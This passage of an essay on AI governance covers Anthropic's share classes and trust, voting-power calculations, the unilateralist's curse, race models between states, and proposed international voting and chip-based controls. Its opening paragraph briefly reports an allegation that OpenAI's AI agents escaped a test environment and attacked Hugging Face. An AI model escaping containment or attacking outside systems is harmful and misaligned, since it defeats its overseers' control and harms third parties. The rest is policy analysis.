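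OpenAI's experience suggests that a committee also needs power over testing and must learn promptly what happens during tests, since it can't respond to warnings it doesn't receive. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the company already had a safety committee with the power to halt releases. California alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped from the test environment.

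A law requiring AI companies to have a committee that can override investors could make it easier for such a committee to withstand a staff revolt. In 2023, OpenAI's employees could escape their board by moving to Microsoft. If Microsoft had needed a committee with the same powers, moving there would have been a less useful way to avoid a safety decision, though the new committee might still have judged the risk differently.

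## Dividing votes among founders, a trust and shareholders

Anthropic's seven founders all used to work at OpenAI. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He said it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Anthropic divides power differently, with a trust run by outsiders choosing most of the directors and the founders controlling most other shareholder votes. The investors who bought shares in November 2026 can't win a vote against either.

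### A trust that chooses directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who are not allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic. When the company announced the Trust in 2023, it said that trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their successors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that one seat was empty in October 2026. The other four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

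The Trust owns a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The share carries no right to profits and has no expiry date.

The Trust gained this power in stages, electing one of five directors at first, two from July 2024 and three from November 2024. The timing depended on fundraising. Under the charter, the last stage began eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, or in May 2027 if that came sooner. Outsiders therefore gained control of the board as investors put in more money. Since the listing, the Trust can elect four of the seven directors, and the founders and public shareholders elect the other three, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Two of those three are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the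 board.

The Trust has sometimes been slow to use its power. It was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic didn't announce that the Trust had chosen Jay Kreps until May 2024. One trustee left in December 2023 and another in April 2024, and a later comment on the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* complained that the Trust hadn't replaced either of them.

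Trustees don't run the company or set its strategy. They can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and they have no power like that of OpenAI's safety committee to halt a release. To stop one, they need the directors they chose to vote against it. If the other three directors all favour release, the Trust needs the votes of all four of its own directors. If each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing with the trustees, the Trust would block the release only 66% of the time. The trustees could replace a director who disagreed, but the company might already have released the model by then.

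### When a majority of directors was not enough

Anthropic's March 2025 charter contained a rule that could have left the Trust's directors one vote short of approving certain decisions. Holders of preferred stock, the kind of share that investors in private companies usually buy, could elect one director. While they held that right, decisions listed in a separate agreement with investors might need approval from either that director or at least 61% of the directors then serving.

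| Directors serving | Chosen by the Trust | Their share of the board | Votes needed to reach 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 57% | 5 |
| 6 (one of the other three seats empty) | 4 | 67% | 4 |

Three directors out of five is 60%, just short of the 61% threshold, so whoever wrote the rule probably had a five-member board in mind. On a board of seven, the Trust's directors would still have needed one more vote, unless one of the other seats was empty.

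This mattered most for replacing the chief executive. If the investors' agreement covered that decision, the Trust could have chosen most of the board and still been unable to replace him without an ally. The charter also gave the chief executive a second vote to break ties, except where he had a conflict of interest.

The 61% rule seems to have ended with the listing, because it applied only while preferred holders could elect a director. Today the Trust elects four directors, and holders of Class F and Class A shares elect the rest. Unless the new charter has a similar rule, four votes should now be enough for any ordinary board decision, including replacing the chief executive.

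### Five classes of share

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share | No |
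| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors, from a single share | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Popular AI (2026) says in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the employees' votes cover "specified protections". These votes don't appear to give staff any say over releases, so a researcher worried about a release would still have to persuade a manager or a director.

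A Class N share becomes a Class A share when a partner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake on the stock market, the public's 49.9% of the votes would be spread over more Class A shares, and the founders would still hold 50.1%. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds another 846.8 million Class N shares, which also carry no votes and which Lichtenberg puts at roughly 5% of the company.

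General shareholder votes cover shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the Trust doesn't choose. Delaware law usually requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger or a change to the charter. The Trust's directors and the founders can each block such changes, but neither group can make them alone.

### How four founders can decide a vote

The seven members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them can direct 50.1% of the company's general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and people often call him a co-founder, but he isn't a member.

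According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a summary of the final prospectus, the Class F share's number of votes adjusts for each vote to keep its weight at 50.1%, so Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without weakening the founders' voting power. Some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority. If the members can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the votes of Class A holders, provided enough of those holders take part.

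The founders can keep this power after giving up nearly all of their stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each of them, including some stock options and, in Dario Amodei's case, shares he votes for other people. Together they have about 1.7 billion shares, or about 10% of the company, given that 846.8 million shares are about 5%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. If all seven did that, they would own about 0.2% of Anthropic and control most of its shareholder votes.

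The founders' pledges might make them more careful, since owners with small stakes lose less when a company gives up profit to avoid harm. But an owner with a small stake also loses little from a foolish decision. The pledges also cover only money, and a founder might still care a great deal about winning a race against OpenAI.

A founder who quits, dies, sells too many shares or is removed for cause can lose their place in Founder LLC. If fewer than three eligible members remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. Class A holders would then decide general matters and elect three directors, while the Trust would still choose the other four.

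These rules would affect a revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023. The Trust's directors could vote four to three to replace Dario Amodei, and the founders couldn't vote those directors out. If five or more founders resigned in protest, they would risk losing the Class F share, though only after about 18 months. That gives them a reason to stay and argue. But the company could collapse long before then, and hundreds of employees have no Class F votes to lose.

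### What a public shareholder's vote is worth

The Banzhaf index measures voting power by how often a voter can change a result. The calculation covers every possible combination of yes and no votes. A voter has a swing in each combination where the result would change if that voter switched sides. The voter's index is its share of all voters' swings.

In a simple-majority vote at Anthropic, if all seven founders vote yes or no, at least four of them will be on the same side. The Class F share follows that side, and its 50.1% of the vote decides the result. A founder has a swing when the other six split three against three, which happens in 20 of the 64 combinations, or 31%. The founders have equal numbers of swings, so by this measure each has one seventh of the power and public shareholders have none. Anthropic warns Class A holders in its filing that they generally can't affect a result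 "regardless of how they vote".

This changes if one founder leaves. The remaining six can split three to three, in which case the Class F share follows the Class A vote. A proposal passes with the support of four founders, or of three founders and a majority of Class A votes. The rule is the same as in a committee of seven where the Class A holders together have one seat. The table gives the index for each size of Founder LLC, assuming that nobody abstains and that enough Class A holders vote.

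| Founders left | Each founder's power | Power of all Class A holders together |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14% | 0% |
| 6 | 14% | 14% |
| 5 | 20% | 0% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 0% |

Public shareholders gain power when the first founder leaves and lose it when the second does. This is probably unintended, since it results only from the rule for ties. Even with six founders, the 14% is shared among all Class A holders, so an ordinary investor's part is negligible.

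The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which poorly describes people who have worked together for years. The founders left OpenAI as a group and have stayed together. If they always agree, ties never happen and public shareholders have no influence on general matters, however many founders remain. One founder's 14% would also mean little in practice, because the others would never be evenly divided.

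The same method shows how much power the 61% rule would have taken from the Trust. On a board of seven that decides by simple majority, four Trust directors who vote together have all the power. If a decision takes five votes, they need one of the other three. The Trust's group has a swing in seven of the eight combinations of votes among those three, all except the one where all three vote no. Each of the other directors has a swing in only one case, when the Trust's group votes yes and the remaining two vote no. The Trust's group therefore has 70% of the power and each of the other directors has 10%.

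### Who can change or end the Trust

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the lawyers who helped design the Trust described three ways to amend it. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the Trust could elect a majority of the board, with the directors. As a failsafe, a supermajority of shareholders could also act without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise over time, because the company would have more experience of the Trust and a stronger commitment would matter more as AI became more powerful.

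AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI companies' safety practices, obtained Anthropic's charter from Delaware in 2024 and published its voting thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The thresholds rose in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. The charter offered two routes.

| | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
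| One combined vote | 75% of all votes | 85% of all votes |
| Or separate votes by: | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | A majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock, from an early funding round | A majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | A majority | 75% |

The combined vote counted all shares that could vote on general matters. It left out the Trust's own Class T share and non-voting preferred stock. Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so they couldn't use the failsafe, which critics had once worried they might control.

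Two founders could probably block the separate votes. If the seven held equal amounts of voting common stock, five of them would have 71% of it, which is below 75%, so at least six would have to agree. To block the combined vote, opponents needed more than 15% of all votes. The founders' 1.7 billion shares would exceed that only if there were fewer than about 11.3 billion voting shares. Anthropic has about 17 billion shares in all, so the founders could have blocked the vote alone if roughly a third or more of those shares carried no votes. Otherwise they would have needed support from other voters.

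The charter also required at least 75% of the board to approve any change to the Trust's powers. On a board of seven, that means six directors, including at least three of the Trust's four. AI Lab Watch found this hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of a failsafe that worked without the trustees' consent. One possible explanation is that the failsafe is in the Trust Agreement, a separate document that Anthropic hadn't published. Another is that three of the Trust's directors, who aren't trustees themselves, might agree to a change that the trustees opposed.

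Going public would have made the 85% rule very hard to use, because the rule counted all existing votes, including those nobody cast. Many small investors never vote. If the holders of 16% of the votes did nothing, the failsafe could not be used even if everyone else supported it.

The Class F share could matter even more. Libnanews reports that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment, but doesn't list them. If Anthropic kept the 85% rule and counted the Class F share, other shareholders would have at most 49.9% of the votes, and any four founders could block changes to the Trust. To end the Trust, those four would need another 34.9 percentage points, or 70% of all Class A votes. Investors could then use the failsafe only if they and the founders agreed. If the Class F share doesn't count, investors could in principle act against the founders' wishes, but the founders' own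 Class A shares and any unvoted shares would count against them.

Anthropic has prepared for the possibility that the Class T share disappears or ends up with someone who doesn't share the company's mission. According to Reuters' report on KSL, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Once the Class F share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size. With no Trust either, a hostile buyer could replace at most three of the seven directors at one annual meeting, and would have to wait until the next one to win a majority.

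### Whether the Trust is too weak or too strong

Before AI Lab Watch obtained the charter, it suggested that the Trust might be powerless, because shareholders could apparently overrule it and nobody outside the company knew how many shareholders that would take. The charter's thresholds resolved much of this concern. AI Lab Watch still worried about the unpublished Trust Agreement, which allowed the company and some long-standing shareholders to enforce the Trust. An independent person later told AI Lab Watch that this was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the Trust broke its own rules, but AI Lab Watch hadn't verified that.

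The charter also gave the Trust weak protection against a sudden takeover. Anthropic had to give the Trust five days' notice before selling or transferring stock with half or more of the company's votes. That is enough time to hire a lawyer, but probably not to stop a sale that the founders and investors had already agreed on.

A better reason to think the Trust is weak is that its power depends on the trustees and the directors they choose. None of the four trustees became known for work on AI safety, although Anthropic wants some trustees to have expertise in it. The trustees may have to judge whether their chosen directors are asking the right questions about a new model, and they depend on the company for much of their information. Their full legal power over four board seats achieves little if they pick directors who rarely disagree with management.

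Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fried and Reiter regard Anthropic as a better model than OpenAI because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the Trust. This failsafe gives guardians a reason not to provoke a fight that could destroy the company. The Trust's designers also called it an experiment, which is easier to defend if somebody can end it. But Fried and Reiter wrote before the terms of the listing were public. If the founders can now block the failsafe, investors have lost much of the protection that made Anthropic look better, and the Trust may be almost as hard to remove as OpenAI's Foundation.

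For an ordinary investor, the Trust and the founders together may have too much power. Anthropic warned in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests over any period. The Trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of the executives the board supervises, on that committee.

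Whether this is excessive depends on what the Trust is for. If it exists to stop investors from forcing an early release, it looks strong, because no investor can remove its four directors in an ordinary vote. It looks much weaker as a check on the founders, who run the company, know more than the trustees and have to approve any merger or change to the charter. So an investor who fears recklessness and one who fears excessive caution could both object to this arrangement.

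### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes, partly to protect them from pressure by other shareholders, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). Founders of other large AI developers have similar protection. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through a class of shares with extra votes. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of a class of shares with ten votes each, while ordinary Class A shares have one vote and Class C shares none. SpaceX, which also develops AI, went public in 2026 with super-voting shares that concentrate power in Elon Musk's hands.

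With ten votes per share, a founder who owns a fraction f of the company has

10f/(10f + 1 − f)

of the votes, if everyone else has one vote per share. This is more than half whenever f is above 1/11, or about 9%. Anthropic's founders own about 10%, so such shares would have given them roughly 53% of the votes if every share could vote. After they gave away 80% of their holdings, they would have had only 17%. The Class F share keeps them at 50.1% either way.

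Founders' votes at Meta and Alphabet depend on the shares they own, so a founder who sells enough shares loses control, which gives outsiders some hope of a change. Anthropic's founders can sell or give away most of their shares before losing control. However, no single founder can win a general vote at Anthropic, whereas Zuckerberg can decide one at Meta alone, even when he is mistaken and nobody else agrees. The jury theorem favours seven founders over one only if they judge independently, and people who founded a company together probably make many of the same mistakes.

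Anthropic's Trust chooses most of the company's directors without owning an economic stake. Meta and Alphabet have no such body. The New York Times Company is a closer comparison, because its controlling family elects most of the board through a special class of stock while other shareholders elect the rest. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, however, the family has a financial stake in the company.

Unequal voting rights are becoming more common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, including 15 of the 31 technology companies, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have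 trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founder control raises returns, because founders of very promising companies can demand more votes when investors are eager to buy. Ritter's figures also measure returns to shareholders, which leave out most of the harm that a dangerous AI model could do to anyone else.

### Reading the result of a shareholder proposal

Shareholders of a listed company can propose resolutions, such as one asking the company to publish more about the risks of its AI models. At a company with a controlling founder, the published result is a poor guide to what other investors think. Suppose a founder has 60% of the votes and opposes a proposal that receives 22% of all votes. The proposal loses by 78% to 22%, but the other shareholders have only 40% of the votes, so 55% of their votes supported it.

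Finding the independent vote at Anthropic takes two steps. The first is to remove the Class F votes. If the founders use Class F against a proposal and its published support is 20%, it won 40% of Class A votes. The second is to remove the founders' own Class A shares, which they may vote separately from Class F. If those shares make up 15% of Class A and all oppose the proposal, 47% of the independent votes supported it. Both calculations assume that everyone votes. A company could publish the independent figure beside the official one at almost no cost, and the figure would be most useful where independent shareholders can't win.

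Such a figure could persuade the board but not bind it. For years, Meta pushed back against shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the same subject. Meta might not have avoided the cost by listening earlier, but its shareholders had identified an expensive problem. Anthropic's trustees could use a similar warning, since they can replace four directors. A large independent vote against the company's safety policy would give the trustees good reason to ask those directors for an explanation.

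## Keeping outvoted developers and states from acting alone

Anthropic's charter can stop Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model, but it can't stop another company from releasing a similar one. Suppose five developers could each build the same risky system and four decide against it. The fifth can still build it, and the consequences affect everyone. A vote among the five achieves little unless it binds those who are outvoted. OpenAI's board had a similar problem in 2023, when it couldn't uphold its decision to fire Sam Altman after staff threatened to leave.

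### Five developers who mean well

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, showed that such a group goes ahead too often even if every member cares only about the common good. Suppose the project is harmful, each developer has a 10% chance of misjudging it as good, and their errors are independent. Each developer holds back with probability 0.9, so all five hold back with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59. The chance that at least one goes ahead is the remaining 41%. With N developers and an error rate of p, it is

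1 − (1 − p)^N.

With ten developers the chance is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%.

Under a binding majority vote, the project goes ahead only if at least three of the five developers misjudge it. There are ten ways to choose three developers, so the chance of exactly three errors is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%. Four errors add 0.045% and five add 0.001%, for a total of 0.86%. The vote makes the harmful project about 48 times less likely than if any one developer could proceed alone.

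Both figures assume that the developers' judgments are independent. If all five trusted the same faulty test, the project would go ahead 10% of the time with or without a vote. If there were a 50% chance that they all relied on that test, the figures would be 25% without a vote and 5% with one. AI developers hire from the same pool of researchers and often use similar tests, so a vote would probably help them less than it would if their judgments were independent.

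The chance that someone goes ahead with a harmful project also depends on the size of the harm. Bostrom and colleagues assume that each person's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error that follows a bell curve. If the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), at least one of four people who can each act alone will go ahead about half the time. With five people, the chance is 95% if the harm is a tenth of a standard deviation and 11% if it is two standard deviations. The curse therefore mostly produces mildly bad projects, unless people's errors are very large, as they may well be for a kind of AI system that nobody has built before.

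Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken developer can block a good project. If each of five developers has a 10% chance of misjudging a good project as harmful, at least one will block it 41% of the time, while a majority would block it only 0.86% of the time. But at the same error rate, all five would consent to a harmful project only once in 100,000 cases, so vetoes can still be the better rule if a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong refusal.

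### Three ways to hold back

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who care about the common good and could act or block alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to remove the group's bias. They suggest three ways to do this.

The developers could share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This is the best solution when it works, but developers may not know who else is considering the project, and the evidence may itself be dangerous to share. A company that finds a much cheaper way to train powerful models can't ask its rivals whether to publish the method without revealing that it exists. People also often still disagree after hearing all the arguments.

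A developer could instead discount its own judgment. The winner of an auction has probably overestimated the item's value, so careful bidders offer less than their estimate. Similarly, a developer that finds itself alone in favour of a project should suspect that it has made the largest error. In the paper's example, good and bad projects are equally common, and errors are as widely spread as the projects' true values. Four developers then do best if each acts only when a project looks at least one standard deviation better than doing nothing. If a project is really one standard deviation worse than doing nothing, this rule reduces the chance that somebody acts from 50% to 9%. A project that is one standard deviation better still goes ahead 94% of the time.

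That is a large gain for a small loss, and the developers don't have to talk to each other. But they need to know how many others could act, how unreliable everyone's judgment is, and that the others are following the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can usually manage this.

Developers could also keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest of five people decide, cuts the chance of the harmful project going ahead from 41% to 10%. Bostrom and colleagues prefer deferring to existing laws and customs where these prevent people from acting alone, and holding a majority vote where they don't. If a vote is impossible, each person can try to predict how it would have gone.

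Deciding who should take part in such a vote is hard. Counting only those able to carry out the project excludes people who gave up that ability because they thought the project was wrong. Suppose nine companies could have built a risky system, and four dropped out because they considered it too dangerous. If the other five vote three to two in favour, the project passes, although the original nine would have rejected it six to three. This restriction also excludes everyone else the project would affect. On the other hand, the group may have good reason to exclude a developer that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result.

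A broader objection is that the principle of conformity would have stopped some people who were right. Galileo would have obeyed the Church, and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, would have deferred to colleagues who presumably opposed the leak. Bostrom and colleagues find the Galileo case embarrassing for their argument. They reply that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures, and that scholars in Galileo's time were probably too deferential for other reasons. Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. These replies are reasonable, but they show that the principle depends on who votes and how timid the group is. The principle could also help a cartel stay together. It seems strongest for an irreversible release by companies that already reward boldness, and weakest for an employee deciding whether to report wrongdoing.

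### When developers agree about the danger and race anyway

A developer that correctly judges a project to be dangerous may still go ahead because it expects a rival to build the system if it doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the leading labs as being in this position.

A developer that has misjudged the risk would refuse even a pause that everyone joined, but evidence might change its mind. One that is only racing already agrees about the danger, so more evidence won't stop it, but it would accept a pause if everyone else did.

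A vote doesn't end a race by itself either. Even if all five developers vote to stop, each could gain by continuing in secret, so the group also needs inspections and penalties. If cheating is worth $10 billion and inspectors catch half of all cheats, the fine has to be more than $20 billion to deter cheating. But no fine would work if the winner of the race could ignore it.

### When two states would both rather stop

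*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that could develop superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant work. Each state decides once whether to race or pause. Pausing slows a state's work but makes its system completely safe. Racing makes a state more likely to finish first, but if a racing state does finish first, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both states equally.

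A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all). Each state loses C in a catastrophe. A state's chance of winning depends on how far ahead it is and on how uncertain the technology is. Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all, and uncertainty is at the lower of the paper's two example levels. Racing while the rival pauses would raise a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The paper's formulas give these payoffs.

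| What happens | Payoff if a catastrophe costs 1 | Payoff if a catastrophe costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both states pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races and the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| This state pauses and the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Both states race | 0.28 | −0.03 |

If the harm from a catastrophe is 1, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. If the harm is 3, neither state wants to break a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. An agreement could then hold without penalties, as long as each state can see that the other is keeping to it.

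One situation changes to the other when C is about 1.6. When C is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, these thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins.

Agreement is harder in one respect when one state has a clear lead. A state that would win 88% of the time if both paused will pause whatever its rival does once C is above about 1.4. The weaker state keeps racing until C is about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

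Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, and that rising concern about AI makes one more plausible. The model shows that racing isn't always rational, but it is weaker evidence that a moratorium is near. The signs of rising concern are mostly open letters, opinion polls and summits, which don't show how much a government thinks it would lose. Any government that considered extinction ten times worse than losing the race, and accepted the 15% risk estimate, should already have paused alone. None has, so governments presumably think the risk is lower or doubt that a pause would make AI safe.

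The model also leaves out third countries, repeated decisions, domestic politics and the possibility that the losing state carries on. The authors expect that adding countries would make a moratorium less likely to hold. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### How states share out votes

If states agreed to decide together, they would need a voting rule. Among international organisations founded in the decades after the Second World War, about 45% used majority voting, 35% required unanimity and 20% gave members different numbers of votes.

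Suppose ten states form a body to govern AI and weight their votes by computing power. State A has 60% of the votes, State B has 20% and the other eight have 2.5% each. The table compares four possible rules.

| Rule for adopting a decision | Who can block it |
|---|---|
| One vote each, with seven votes needed | Any four states |
| Weighted votes, with 85% needed | A alone, B alone, or seven of the small states |
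| Two chambers, one for A and B and one for the rest, with a majority needed in each | A alone, B alone, or four of the small states |
| One vote each, with six votes needed and vetoes for A and B | A alone, B alone, or five of the small states |

Giving each state one vote treats them equally, but powerful states rarely let a body that votes this way bind them. The UN General Assembly uses this rule on most questions, and its resolutions generally don't bind members. Under the rule in the first row, the eight small states could order A and B to stop all training, so A and B would probably never join.

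The International Monetary Fund weights votes mainly by the size of members' economies and requires 85% of the vote for its most important decisions. The United States has about 17%, so it is the only country that can block them alone. Weighting works best when there is an obvious measure, such as money paid in. Computing power is a poor measure for a body meant to slow AI down, because a state could gain votes by building more data centres.

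Under cameral voting, members with similar interests form groups, and a decision has to pass in each group. The International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, votes this way. A 1994 agreement put the United States in a group of four where it could block a decision with the votes of only two other members, but it still didn't join the Authority. Even a generous share of power may not attract a state that expects to do better alone.

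A UN Security Council decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no objection from any of the five permanent members. If stopping an AI developer required an order from the Council, the developer's own government could often block the order. If developers needed a license from the Council to start a training run, any permanent member could block the license.

Intelsat, an early satellite organisation, had a way to limit deadlock. Under its interim rules, the United States held a majority of the votes but needed support from members holding another 12.5% to decide important matters. After 60 days, that requirement fell to 8.5%, which the United States could meet without any European support. A similar rule for AI could let a small group impose a short pause but require broader support to extend it.

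States can usually leave an international body that outvotes them. In trade, this discourages the majority from exploiting other members, but in AI, the other members fear that a state will leave in order to race. The founders of the World Trade Organization dealt with a related problem by withdrawing from the old trade agreement and offering its benefits only to countries that accepted the new one. States that control advanced chips could similarly allow their sale only to members.

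### Rules built into AI chips

A state might find it harder to ignore a vote if its own chips enforced the result. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a proposed device that would be sealed against tampering and would control what an AI chip can do. The device could, for instance, keep the chip out of training runs above a certain size. States would change the rules by signing a software update.

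In the simplest version, every one of a small group of major states or blocs has to sign. This protects each of them from rules aimed at it, but it also lets the state most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules are. The alternative is to require a supermajority of k out of n votes, in which case a state needs n − k + 1 votes to block a change alone, or 26 votes if the threshold is 75 out of 100. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because the others could otherwise vote to slow down the type of chip that one country uses most. A state might accept a supermajority if it couldn't tell in advance whether it would be in the minority.

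The device also needs a default for when the states fail to agree on an update. Each update would expire after, say, three months, so that nobody could keep using old rules. If the states hadn't agreed on a new one by then, every chip would lock, so any state could threaten to block agreement to win concessions. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules, but with only three members, two could refuse to extend them and make demands of the third.

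An extension can also be abused. A few states could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly sign an extension of the old ones for their own data centres. Requiring more signatures makes this harder but brings back the threat of a lockout. A better solution might be fallback rules that take effect when an update expires, allowing ordinary uses of AI but forbidding advanced research. Refusing to sign would then do much less damage, and states might accept a supermajority more readily. However, Aarne and Petrie consider the fallback very difficult to build into early versions.

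This is the only proposal here that could enforce a vote even if nobody cooperated at the time. But it can't control chips without the device, so inspectors would still have to find them.

### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They accept that governments don't yet have the will to sign it.

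The draft treaty bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, and smaller runs need no permission. The treaty also restricts research into better training methods and requires states to move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored buildings.

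An Executive Council governs the treaty. Its first members are the United States and China, and it can act only if they agree. Each can also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system day to day. Other countries can join the treaty, but they have no vote on the council unless its members admit them.

Because the ban is the default, a divided council leaves it in place, which suits the treaty's purpose. But a divided council also can't lower the training limit when it needs to fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability drops by two thirds each year. If secret research kept up that pace, a fixed limit would allow nine times as much effective training after two years. The head of the technical body can tighten the limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China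 approve it.

Both countries must also agree to a surprise inspection of a suspected site, so either could refuse an inspection of its own data centres. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both run their own intelligence operations and by protecting whistleblowers.

If a state sees credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, it may take "protective actions", including sabotage and military strikes. These are a last resort, and the council reviews them afterwards. But a state doesn't need a vote before it acts, which brings back the unilateralist's curse. If five states each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a rival is cheating, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will. Requiring two states to agree on the evidence would reduce the chance of a mistaken attack to 8%, but it would also slow the response to a real violation.

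### Who would decide under the plans of late 2026

The July 2026 letter from AI company staff to the US government had 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). The letter is mainly about racing, and refers to "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, it asks for the means to slow down later and doesn't call for a slowdown now. It doesn't specify who would order a slowdown or by what vote.

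In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that relies largely on measures such as safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Each company still decides for itself, so the accord doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse or end the race.

Under Amodei's November plan, the government would have the final say on models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, reports that public agencies or licensed outside testers would test models. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. The plan contains no vote, so much depends on who judges the safeguards.

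Critics think this is too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's broader strategy of leading the field in order to raise its safety standards, because it encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence too. In October, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft law the company had circulated might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now.

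*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, the three most serious proposals in Congress. *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (Kyler, 2026) describes two more.

| Bill | Who would decide | By what rule |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act; SAFE AI Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The government can block dangerous models |
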